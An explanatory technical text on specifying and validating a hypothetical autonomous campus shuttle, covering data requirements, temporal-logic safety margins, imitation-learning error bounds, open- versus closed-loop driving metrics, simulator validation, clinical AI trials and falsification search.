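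Engineers can write a conventional specification for the brakes, but the detector's specification is its training examples, so the National Academies committee asks designers to specify those examples deliberately. For each scenario and learned component, the designers state how much training data they need and what variation it must contain. To find the amount, they collect some data, train a model, and plot a learning curve of accuracy against the number of examples. Suppose the detector misses 8% of pedestrians at dusk after training on 1,000 dusk images, 4% after 4,000, and 2% after 16,000. If the pattern continues, reaching 1% will take 64,000 images. The developer can pay for them, or accept 2% and make the shuttle drive more slowly at dusk.

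The committee describes the accuracy target as a compromise between the cost of data, the component's error rate, and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. Engineers may therefore adjust a component's target to what the model can achieve, provided that the rest of the design makes up the difference and the system still meets the original limit on close passes.

This differs considerably from ordinary machine learning, which assumes that training and test data come from one fixed distribution. Under the committee's process, developers engineer the data so that the model reaches the required accuracy in each scenario, and high accuracy at noon can no longer make up for low accuracy at dusk. But a specification made of examples is always incomplete, so it depends on the model behaving sensibly between them, which the committee admits is difficult for some algorithms. The committee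 calls the approach promising but says it needs new tools for specifying data, so the process is better read as a well-argued proposal than as established practice.

The committee also wants a separate verification and validation team to write its own data requirements and collect its own data. In the hedge example, the developer's annotators skipped half-hidden people, but a team that starts from the university's requirement would have no reason to do so.

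### From a sentence to a calculation

Testers may have thousands of runs to judge, so they need a rule that a computer can apply. Signal temporal logic is a language for such rules. It combines comparisons between numbers, such as "distance is at least 1 metre", with operators for time, such as "always" and "eventually". The constraint from H-1 becomes

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}\,(d(t) \ge 1)$$

where d(t) is the distance in metres between the shuttle and the pedestrian at time t, and **G**, for "globally", means "always".

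A run either satisfies this formula or violates it, but testers usually want to know by how much. The specification margin, which the literature calls "robustness", gives the answer. For this formula it is the smallest difference between the distance and the limit:

$$\rho(\varphi) = \min_t\,(d(t) - 1)$$

If the measured distances in one run are 6, 2.5, 1.2 and 1.4 metres, they differ from the 1-metre minimum by 5, 1.5, 0.2 and 0.4 metres, and the margin is the smallest difference, +0.2 metres. In a second run the smallest distance is 0.7 metres, so the margin is −0.3 metres. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on a software library that calculates such margins, gives a similar pair of examples for a signal that must stay at or below 1.1. The signal stays within the limit by 0.048 in one run and exceeds it by 0.198 in the other.

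Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, define the margin by how much disturbance a run can tolerate before the verdict changes. They show two signals that satisfy the same rule, one only barely, and a little added noise makes that one fail. The hypothetical shuttle's first run has a margin of +0.2, so its verdict holds as long as every distance measurement is off by less than 0.2 metres. If the instrument is accurate only to 0.25 metres, the first run might be a violation, and the second is a violation regardless.

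The distance can also dip between two measurements. Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which sampled values are enough to judge the continuous signal. A shuttle moving at 5 metres per second and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 can approach each other at up to 6.5 metres per second. With one measurement per second, a close pass could happen entirely between two readings. With 20 per second, the distance can fall at most about 0.16 metres below the lower of two neighbouring readings, so a margin of +0.2 would be enough to rule out a violation between them.

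Search algorithms can use the margin to look for conditions that bring a run closer to failure. The margin is a poor measure of harm, though, because passing someone at 0.7 metres gives −0.3 whether the shuttle is moving slowly or at full speed.

### A faulty rule and its repair

Suppose the invented shuttle has stopped 3 metres from a pedestrian, who then walks up to read the timetable on its side. The distance falls to 0.4 metres and the margin to −0.6, twice as bad as in the run with the close pass, although the shuttle has behaved correctly. The university's sentence was about the shuttle coming within 1 metre of a pedestrian, but the formula depends only on the distance, regardless of who reduces it. The mistake was already in H-1, since a shuttle that stays parked does not injure someone who walks up to it. Training the planner to satisfy this formula might produce a shuttle that backs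 away from people.

The repaired rule applies only while the shuttle is moving:

$$\varphi' = \mathbf{G}\,\big(v(t) > 0.1 \rightarrow d(t) \ge 1\big)$$

Here v(t) is the speed in metres per second, and 0.1 allows for a little noise in the speed measurement. "If the shuttle moves, the distance is at least 1" is the same as "the shuttle is not moving, or the distance is at least 1". For an "or", the margin is the larger of the two parts:

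$$\rho(\varphi') = \min_t \max\,\big(0.1 - v(t),\; d(t) - 1\big)$$

While the pedestrian reads the timetable, the two parts are 0.1 and −0.6, so the rule holds with a margin of +0.1. If the shuttle was driving at 2 metres per second when it came within 0.7 metres of someone, the parts are −1.9 and −0.3, and the run still fails with a margin of −0.3. The new rule also catches a shuttle that sets off while someone is standing next to it. However, the margin now compares a speed with a distance, so engineers have to rescale the two or report the smallest distance separately.

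The repaired rule still has a gap, because a shuttle that never leaves its depot satisfies it. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, because the rule holds only when the situation it covers never arises. In an example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, every request must receive a response within five time units, and a run without any requests passes with a positive margin. Their software can separate inputs from outputs, and then reports an infinite margin for the output, which shows that the run did not test the response.

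The university can deal with this by counting only real encounters and by adding a requirement for usefulness:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,600]}\,(\text{the shuttle is at its next stop})$$

**F**, for "finally", means "at some time", here within 600 seconds of departure. The university might require this for 95% of trips. A very cautious shuttle would then pass the safety requirement and fail this one. The two requirements can also conflict. If somebody stands beside the shuttle for ten minutes, the shuttle cannot satisfy both, so the specification needs an exception, such as not counting this waiting time.

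The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes mistakes that engineers without experience in autonomy make when writing requirements. They specify that a robot arm "shall not contact objects" and also that it "shall grasp the tool", which is an object. They then try to fix the first rule by listing objects to avoid, but the list omits anything nobody expected in the workspace. Other teams delete every behaviour requirement as untestable, which leaves the designer with little to work from. The Department recommends stating what the system must achieve rather than how, recording which decisions the system will make, documenting assumptions about its surroundings, and testing the requirements for conflicts.

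### Checking the specification itself

There is good evidence that people are bad at checking a specification by reading its formulas. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a set of temporal-logic rules would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. The robots had to avoid opponents and bring back the flag, so the rules covered both safety and success. On average, participants chose the right answer out of three 45% of the time. They tended to approve specifications, including faulty ones, and were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but presenting the rules as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference.

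The task was unfamiliar and only 13 participants knew formal methods well, so experienced engineers working on their own system may do better. Still, someone's approval of a formula is weak evidence that it is the right one. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of misconceptions about a related logic, points out that no later step guards against a wrong formula, because the software applies whatever property the user wrote.

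Software can find some faults in specifications. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes an automatic check of 87 specifications that people, mostly with an engineering background, had written from descriptions of car systems. The software looked for rules that are always or never true, redundant parts, and parts that have no effect. Only 68 specifications passed all three stages. These checks don't use any knowledge of what the author wanted, so they can't detect a rule that is logically sound but expresses the wrong requirement. The rule that the stopped shuttle failed would pass them because it has none of these logical faults.

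Independent drafts can expose such mistakes. The National Academies committee suggests that several teams develop the requirements separately, and regards good agreement between them as an important sign of validity. In the shuttle example, one team might write "distance" and another "distance while moving", which would prompt them to discuss which is right. Agreement is weaker evidence if the teams share a background and assumptions.

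People can also judge examples instead of formulas. The university could show pedestrians, drivers and wheelchair users short animations of runs close to the limit, and ask which ones are acceptable. If their answer differs from the formula's result, either the formula or the original requirement has to change. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) automates part of this process. The software prompts a user to label individual runs as right or wrong and works out a formula from the labels, so the user never has to write any logic. The paper's worked example, a robot that fetches and delivers objects, uses a simulated user, so it does not show how well the method works with people who hesitate or contradict themselves. The Department of Defense recommends a less technical version, in which operators and end users check storyboards of the system's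 tasks before development continues.

Reviewers should also ask how the outcome will be measured. If the distances in the hypothetical shuttle's log come from its own detector, the log will omit any pedestrian the detector missed. Neither the encounter nor a close pass will be recorded, so the worst failures will improve the reported rate. The specification should therefore name an independent source of measurements, such as fixed cameras along the path or a tracked dummy.

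### What resists formal statement

Some requirements are hard to write down because the formal language isn't expressive enough. Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues explain in *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* that signal temporal logic cannot describe certain oscillations, because it cannot refer back to a signal's value at an earlier moment. A more expressive logic can, and it covered all the requirements in their aerospace case study. Other requirements are hard to write down because people haven't decided what they mean. The literature uses 16 different features to characterise a "spike" in a signal, so if the university asks for "no sudden jolts", two engineers could reasonably write different rules.

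Perception is even harder to specify. The National Academies committee asks how one would specify that an image contains a car, given only the pixels, and has no general answer. The shuttle's outcome specification largely avoids this problem because testers can measure where the pedestrian is. Testers of general-purpose models often have no such physical quantity to measure.

Broad principles are also hard to measure. The US military requires its AI systems to be responsible, traceable, reliable and governable, but the Department of Defense acknowledges that these principles have no well-established metrics. The university would face the same problem if it required that the shuttle not intimidate people. A speed limit near pedestrians would be measurable and would probably help, but a shuttle that keeps to the limit can still frighten someone with poor eyesight. For requirements like this,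 it is more honest to keep the original sentence in the specification, name the people who will judge whether the shuttle meets it, and have them watch or take part in the tests.

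## Testing the whole system in closed loop

Developers need runs of the hypothetical shuttle before they can evaluate it with either pedestrians' judgments or a formula. Recorded drives are the cheapest source. The developer can feed last month's camera images to the detector and planner and compare the planned path with the one the human driver took. But this open-loop test leaves out how the shuttle's steering changes its next camera image, and that feedback can turn a small error into a large one.

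### How errors compound

Suppose the developer trains the planner by imitation learning, using recordings of a careful human driver. The driver keeps to the middle of the path, so nearly all the images come from there. One poor steering command puts the shuttle 30 centimetres left of the middle. The recordings contain few views from that position, so the next command is more likely to be wrong, and the shuttle may drift to places the recordings don't contain at all. Testing on held-out recordings would not reveal the problem, because the human driver never drifted.

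Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let a task have T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the steps and measured in the situations the expert gets into. If J is the expected total cost, π the imitator and π* the expert, then

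$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The probability that the imitator makes any mistake while still on the expert's path is at most Tε. After a mistake it could be in any state, and at worst it incurs the maximum cost of 1 at all T steps. For a planner that decides ten times a second, five seconds is T = 50 steps. With ε = 0.01, the probability of a mistake is then at most 0.5, and the extra cost is at most 0.5 × 50 = 25.

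Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this bound is tight. An imitator reaches it if it makes all its mistakes on the first step, where it errs half the time, and can never recover from them. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the 50 steps, still without recovery, the expected extra cost would be about 11.

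Ross and colleagues also prove a bound for a more favourable case. Here ε is the error rate in the situations the imitator itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. With u = 1 this comes to 0.5, a fiftieth of the earlier figure, and with u = 4, because the expert needs a few steps to get back on course, it comes to 2. The system's ability to recover therefore matters a great deal. The developer also has to measure the error rate while the imitator is driving, because the expert's recordings can't show how often the imitator errs in the situations it gets itself into.

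Their training method, DAgger, does this by letting the imitator act, asking the expert for the right action in each situation that comes up, adding the answers to the data and retraining. Another remedy is to add artificial deviations to the recordings. The driving system ChauffeurNet used this approach, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Both methods help only with the deviations they produce.

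Later theory has both raised and lowered the estimate. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain imitation can do better than its reputation suggests if developers train with the logarithmic loss, the same cross-entropy used for the shuttle's detector. For a deterministic expert and one policy used at every step, the upper bound on the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did not fall further behind the expert as tasks got longer.

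The result assumes that the set of models the developer chooses from contains the expert's exact policy, which nobody can check for a human driver. Human drivers also vary their actions in the same situation, and for such experts the square can be unavoidable. The theorem also concerns how many demonstrations training needs, so a tester who knows only that the planner errs in 1% of recorded steps cannot use it and must still rely on the bound of 25.

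Steering angles and braking forces are continuous, so an imitator practically never outputs exactly the expert's value, and counting disagreements makes little sense. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error in use can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves, if both the expert and the imitator respond smoothly and without randomness. A deviation of 1 centimetre that grew by 10% per step would reach 1.17 metres after 50 steps.

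Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such systems exist, but an ordinary shuttle need not be one of them. They also find that demonstrations covering a wide enough range of situations prevent the blow-up, and that policies can avoid it in the paper's hard cases by committing to several actions at a time or by drawing actions from a richer random distribution. But if disturbances grow by themselves, no method that only watches the expert is safe. In a simulation the researchers built to be difficult, applying no control eventually worked better than every learned policy.

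Under the theory, the same 1% error could cause anything from half a lost step to a ruined run. Determining which applies would require a detailed model of the shuttle, its surroundings and its training data, and a developer who had that model might as well run it.

### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

Researchers have often scored planners by displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions and those the human driver took. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that a smooth plan can have a similar displacement error to one that brakes and accelerates hard for no reason.

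Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used published results to test the connection between open-loop metrics and closed-loop driving in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Their closed-loop benchmark was Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

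The paper reports a rank correlation of ρ = −0.36 between displacement error and driving score for seven systems. A value of −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a higher driving score, and 0 that the two rankings were unrelated. UniAD had the smallest error and the second-lowest driving score, while Hydra-NeXt had the highest driving score and a mid-ranked error. Recalculating from the paper's seven pairs of numbers gives ρ = −0.14, and leaving out TCP, the system with the largest error, changes it to +0.37, so displacement error would not help anyone choose a planner under any of these values.

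A safety-aware open-loop score did much better. The NAVSIM benchmark takes one planned path of four seconds, plays back the recorded movements of everyone else, and checks the plan against rules:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

A violation of NC (no at-fault collision) or DAC (staying on the drivable area) can reduce the score to zero. TTC measures whether the plan keeps enough time before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. For the eight systems with complete data, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score.

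| System | NAVSIM score | Progress (EP) | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

SafeDrive is the obvious exception. It ranked third in open loop, with the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance, but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly and running out of time.

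That explanation fits their own data badly. The driving scores in the table follow a protocol that reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit, so slow driving should have lowered SafeDrive's score only slightly. Its progress score was also the third highest, above those of VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it in closed loop. The cause is still unknown. Noise is another possible explanation, since SafeDrive trails Hydra-NeXt by 7 points, repeated runs of one model differ by about 5, and published scores typically come from single runs. The behavior of other road users may also matter. In NAVSIM they follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does, so a very defensive plan never leads to the stand-offs it might cause in live traffic.

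With eight systems, the usual approximation puts the true correlation between about 0.5 and 0.98. The seven systems used for displacement error are also too few to establish that its correlation is zero, but they do show that nobody should rely on it. The scoring rules also affect the results. The same Hydra-NeXt model gets 65.9 under one Bench2Drive protocol and 73.9 under the other.

The university in the shuttle example could reasonably use a score like NAVSIM's to discard weak planners early, but it would provide little information about close passes. The driving score mixes progress and safety, and its correlation with the collision component alone was only 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that component.

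### Why Waymo found a close connection

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, reached a more optimistic conclusion at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company. They trained models of one design, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of human driving. They then fine-tuned a series of these models to follow a route and had each one drive in 30-second simulated scenarios. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible futures, selected one as its plan, and carried out the first tenth of a second of it. Some of the other road users repeated recorded movements, and others were controlled by learned models that could react.

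A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell roughly as a power law in pretraining compute, down to a floor. Language models' loss follows the same pattern, as did the driving models' loss, so within this series, models with lower loss had fewer failures.

The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Waymo's models differed only in the scale of training. They shared an architecture, a loss function and a source of data, and the team adjusted each one to be about equally assertive. The systems in the Bench2Drive comparison differ in architecture, sensors, training data and driving style. Any of these differences can change how a planner handles its own mistakes without much effect on its displacement error. Baniodeh and colleagues explain earlier negative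 findings in the same way. Their definition of failure probably also strengthened the link between loss and failure, since two of its three conditions measure departure from the human driver, which is close to what the loss measures.

Experiments with robot arms support this account but also show its limits. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared held-out error with task success for 27 trained versions of robot-control models on a benchmark of 49 simulated tasks. The overall rank correlation between error and success was −0.61. It was −1 when only the number of training steps changed, but +0.90 when only the amount of training data changed, so in that case the versions with lower error tended to succeed less often.

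That last comparison involved only five versions, but they all shared one architecture, so loss may not rank models correctly even within one family. A developer who wants to use loss as a guide should first check it against closed-loop results for each new kind of change.

Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to averaging. A gripper moving a bottle can take many acceptable routes through the air, and these harmless differences from the demonstration dominate the error. The grasp is brief, but the task's success depends on it. The researchers had an AI agent mark such critical intervals in the videos, measured the error only there, and allowed for small differences in timing. The correlation improved to −0.87. Choosing the version with the lowest ordinary error would have given a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best version, whereas choosing by the new measure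 would have selected the best one.

The paper reports limits to this repair. On two of the four real tasks, where different people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations, the correlations were weaker and less consistent. An offline measure also cannot identify a good solution that no demonstrator used. For the shuttle, a similar measure might count only the planner's errors in the two seconds before a pedestrian reaches the path. This would be a better screening test, but the university would still need to observe the shuttle driving.

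Closed-loop averages can also hide weaknesses. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to extract driving models' predictions of where nearby vehicles would go from the models' internal signals. The models' closed-loop results improved with more training data, much as Waymo's did. Yet shortly before near-collisions, the models often registered the critical vehicle too late. Randomly removing other vehicles, which should make driving easier, made them drive worse. Such weaknesses may rarely lower scores in a test set's ordinary scenarios, so a good average over those scenarios is weak evidence of how a model will perform in dangerous ones.

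### From the simulator to the campus

No single closed-loop test is cheap, safe and realistic at once. Engineers therefore use a series of tests in which more and more of the real system and its surroundings take part. For the invented shuttle, the series might look like this:

| Test | What is real | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The software | How the shuttle behaves in many thousands of encounters, including dangerous ones | Effects that the simulator omits or gets wrong |
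| Hardware in the loop | The software, the shuttle's computer and perhaps its brakes | Delays, overloads and lost messages | How real people and real weather behave |
| Silent running | The whole shuttle and the campus, with a human driving | What the inputs look like and how often each situation occurs | What would have happened if the software had been driving |
| Limited field trial | Everything, on a few paths and with a safety driver | How people react to the shuttle and what follows from its actions | Rare failures and conditions outside the trial |

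Of these, only simulation can repeat the case of a child in front of the shuttle ten thousand times. Its results depend on which cases the testers choose to run, and there are separate methods for choosing them.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the shuttle's actual computer receives simulated camera images and sends its commands back to the simulator. Suppose the detector needs 0.3 seconds for three images on the developer's workstation, as the specification assumed, but 0.5 seconds on the shuttle's computer on a hot day. At 5 metres per second, the shuttle travels another metre before it reacts, so it must detect a pedestrian from 10 metres away instead of 9. A software-only simulation would not reveal this problem unless someone had included the extra delay.

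During silent running, a person drives while the software receives live sensor data and records what it would have done. This can reveal that low winter sun blinds a camera every afternoon, or that the planner would have braked for the same shadow forty times in a week. It also shows how often people step out from behind hedges, which testers need in order to weight their simulated scenarios.

Despite the realistic setting, silent running is an open-loop test. If the software would have braked a second before the driver did, the recording doesn't show what the software would have faced next. The pedestrian might have walked on, or stopped and waved the shuttle through. Small disagreements with the driver are easy to interpret, but the large ones matter most, and nobody observed their consequences.

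Only a field trial closes the loop with real people, but the test of the software ends whenever the safety driver takes over. Counting every takeover as a close pass would probably be too harsh, and ignoring takeovers would remove the most informative encounters. One option is to reconstruct the situation in the simulator and let the software continue from the moment of the takeover. Before the trial starts, the university should decide how to count takeovers.

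Field trials are also small. At 500 encounters a day, a ten-day trial gives 5,000 encounters. A shuttle that only just met the limit of 1 close pass in 10,000 encounters would have none in the trial about 60% of the time, and many somewhat worse shuttles would also have none. A short trial is mainly useful for studying frequent events, such as hard braking or pedestrians hesitating, and for finding surprises. Testers should try to reproduce any surprise in the simulator. If they can't, they have found a fault in the simulator.

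### Checking the simulator

Most of the evidence about rare encounters will come from simulation, so the simulator needs validation as well. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that engineers have long used for models of physical systems and adapts it to models with learned parts. Engineers first check whether the software solves its equations correctly (verification). They then adjust uncertain quantities until the model matches measurements (calibration), and finally check whether the equations are the right ones for the purpose (validation).

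Verification uses problems with a known answer. A shuttle that brakes from 5 metres per second at 2.5 metres per second squared stops after exactly 5 metres. A simple simulator that advances in steps of 0.1 seconds and assumes constant speed during each step gives 5.25 metres. An error of 25 centimetres is serious when the limit is 1 metre. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the simulator gives 5.025 metres.

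For calibration, the developer might measure stopping distances on a dry path and adjust the simulated friction to match. Validation needs measurements that were not used in the calibration, preferably of the quantity the university cares about. The testers could send the real shuttle towards a moving dummy 40 times, simulate the same 40 runs, and compare the smallest distance in each run. If the simulator overstates this distance by 0.15 metres on average, and the error varies by about 0.1 metres either way between runs, a simulated clearance of 1.1 metres is not a pass. To account for the error, the testers can correct for its average or require a larger specification margin in simulation.

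Jakeman and colleagues ask modellers to state separately the conditions under which they verify, calibrate, validate and use a model. In their example, modellers of a Greenland glacier can calibrate against its present surface speed and validate against changes over the last decade, but they want to predict its mass in 2100, for which no measurements exist. Less supporting data is available as the conditions get closer to the intended use.

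The shuttle's simulator has the same gap on a smaller scale. Forty track runs with a dummy in daylight support the simulator's results for daylight encounters, and they give some support to its results for dusk if the detector works on realistic images. They give hardly any support to its results for a group of students pushing each other on a wet path. The testers could close part of the gap with more track runs at the edges of the operating domain. For the rest, they have to argue that nothing important changes between the validated conditions and the simulated ones.

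A simulator can also be realistic in some respects and unrealistic in others. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses digital copies of 15 real junctions in Beijing, including the buildings, traffic lights and weather, and fills them with 800 traffic scenes from more than 100 hours of roadside video. The roads and traffic are much closer to reality than in hand-made scenarios, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the car under test. Yu and colleagues chose replay because models of reactive traffic are still immature and can behave unstably at busy junctions.

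That choice is defensible for comparing planners over short scenes, but it doesn't suit the shuttle's main requirement. If the simulated pedestrian never reacts, the shuttle may seem to pass too close to someone who would have stepped back, and if the pedestrian always steps back, the simulator will report too few close passes. The testers could run both versions to see how much the result depends on this assumption. If the shuttle stays below the limit even when pedestrians never react, the testers don't need a good model of human reactions for that requirement.

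A simulator may also be accurate for one planner and wrong for another. *Offline validation*, a set of research notes on robot testing, describes SIMPLER, a simulator that its developers checked against reality using about 1,500 paired simulated and real episodes. The notes report that a later evaluation found SIMPLER's reliability depended on the model under test, and that one model scored near zero in simulation on a task it could do in reality. A simulator that was validated with an earlier planner therefore needs at least a few new paired runs with the current one.

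The SIMPLER paper also proposed a measure called the mean maximum rank violation. It penalizes a simulator for putting pairs of models in the wrong order, and weights each mistake by how far apart the two really are. Swapping planners that succeed 80% and 79% of the time therefore counts much less than swapping planners that succeed 90% and 60% of the time. This suits a developer choosing between planners. It is not enough for the university, which has to know whether one planner meets a fixed limit, because a simulator can rank every planner correctly while making all of them look twice as safe as they are.

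Testing in the developer's training simulator has the same weakness as testing on held-out data from the training source. If simulated pedestrians always look towards the shuttle before crossing, a planner may learn to rely on this and score better in the test as a result. The testers should at least change the pedestrian model, and preferably use a simulator that the developer didn't build.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

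In medicine, feedback arises because staff act on the model's predictions. Suppose a model flags 200 hospital patients as likely to develop septic shock, and without extra treatment 80 of them would. Doctors respond to the alerts by treating these patients early, which prevents half of the cases. Only 40 of the flagged patients now develop shock, so the share of correct alerts appears to fall from 40% to 20%. The model is no worse than before, but it looks worse because the alerts worked. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk.

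A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If a model predicts that a patient will die and the doctors therefore stop intensive treatment, the prediction counts as correct when the patient dies, whether or not treatment would have helped.

Hospitals can avoid both distortions by running the model silently, so that it scores current patients without showing the results to anyone treating them. In *Healthcare AI Evaluation Frameworks*, Venkat (2026) calls such a silent trial a necessary step before full deployment and cites research by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found hospitals seldom take it. Silent trials measure the model on live data and can reveal problems such as laboratory values that arrive too late to be of use. They cannot measure how reliably people and AI work together if the staff don't see the output, although Venkat, who invests in health care companies, says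 they do.

How people use the output needs a separate test, because they may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. janbeger's *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer* summarises a randomised trial from May 2026 in which 44 physicians trained in AI diagnosed written cases. Their accuracy was 84.9% with ordinary AI advice and 73.3% when the advice contained planted errors, although they were free to ignore it. The trial shows how much harm wrong advice can do, but not whether the AI helps overall, which also depends on how often it is wrong and how much its correct advice helps.

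A randomised deployment can answer that question. In the sepsis example, the hospital would show the alerts for a random half of the 200 flagged patients and withhold them for the rest, who would receive the usual care. About 20 of the 100 patients whose alerts were shown would develop shock, compared with about 40 of the other 100. The difference estimates the effect of the alerts, including how staff respond to them. The group without alerts also gives an undistorted figure for the model's accuracy, 40%, because nobody acted on its predictions for those patients.

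Real effects are usually smaller. A trial needs about 2,600 flagged patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 17% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of patients who receive antibiotics within an hour takes only about 390 per group. A short trial in one hospital can therefore usually show whether the alerts change what staff do, but showing that they save lives may take many hospitals. Faster antibiotics are only a proxy for survival, but unlike measures of the system's predictions, they are an effect of deploying it.

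Keeping such trials short and repeating them has practical advantages. Epic replaced its sepsis model within a few years, so a long trial of the first version would have produced its results when hospitals were already abandoning it. A short trial can also fit into a normal rollout, since a hospital that cannot switch on the system in every ward at once can choose the order at random. Such trials are hardest to justify when staff already have strong evidence that the alerts help or harm, because they would then knowingly give one group worse care.

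But a short trial can miss later changes in how staff use the system. They may respond to every alert in the first month and ignore most of them by the sixth. If the same doctors treat both groups, they may apply what they learn from the alerts to everyone, which shrinks the measured difference. Assigning whole wards at random reduces this problem, but the trial then needs more patients because those on the same ward resemble each other.

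The invented shuttle could change its surroundings in a similar way. Students who learn that it always stops may start stepping out in front of it without looking, and the encounters would then differ from those in every earlier recording. The university could choose at random each morning whether the software or a human drives, and compare how often the shuttle brakes hard and how long people wait to cross. A few weeks would probably be enough for those two measures. The daily comparison would miss slow changes in habits, because the same students meet the shuttle on both kinds of day. The university should therefore also compare the first weeks with later ones.

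## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

The hypothetical shuttle's simulator can run thousands of encounters in a night, and the testers should choose them based on what they want to learn. An engineer repairing the planner needs an example of a close pass, and it hardly matters how the testers found it. The university needs to know how often close passes will happen on its campus, and even a long list of examples is not enough to estimate that rate.

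### Three tasks

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate three tasks. Let x stand for everything in an encounter that the shuttle does not control, moment by moment, such as the pedestrian's steps, the light and the grip of the path. Let p(x) be how likely that sequence is on the campus, and ρ(x) the specification margin of the resulting run, which is negative if the run violates the specification. Falsification means finding any violation at all:

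$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } \rho(x) < 0$$

Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the violation with the highest likelihood:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\, p(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad \rho(x) < 0$$

Failure probability estimation asks how often violations of any kind occur:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\rho(x) < 0\}\big]$$

The term in braces is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so its average over encounters as they occur on the campus is the share that involve a violation. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026) also covers falsification and failure probability estimation, and then formal methods, which analyse all possible behaviours of a mathematical model instead of sampling some of them.

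Falsification needs no probabilities, so testers can start it early, but a violation alone may mean little. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many settings a failure is almost always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane too late for any driver to avoid it. The most likely failure is more informative, but it can also mislead, because a shuttle may have thousands of different failures that are each very rare but together occur more often than the university's limit allows.

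### A search that follows the margin

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and stops in front of the shuttle, which is driving at its full 5 metres per second. The testers vary the distance D at which she becomes visible, the time τ that the detector needs, and the deceleration a that the path allows. With the distances from the specification, the margin in metres is

$$\rho = D - 2.5 - 5\tau - \frac{12.5}{a}$$

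The 2.5 metres combine the required clearance with the delays of the planner and the brakes. Testers of a real shuttle would have no such formula and would get each margin by running the simulator. The search changes one value at a time and compares the margins:

| Run | Visible at | Detector needs | Deceleration | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 m | 0.3 s | 2.5 m/s² | +5.00 m | Starting point |
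| 2 | 14 m | 0.3 s | 2.0 m/s² | +3.75 m | Keep |
| 3 | 16 m | 0.3 s | 2.0 m/s² | +5.75 m | Go back to run 2 |
| 4 | 14 m | 0.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | +2.75 m | Keep |
| 5 | 11.5 m | 0.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | +0.25 m | Keep |
| 6 | 11.5 m | 0.6 s | 2.0 m/s² | −0.25 m | Violation found |

The violation in run 6 comes from a combination of a slightly slow detector, a slightly slippery path and a late appearance. No single value is extreme, so a tester who varies one condition at a time from the normal case could easily miss the violation.

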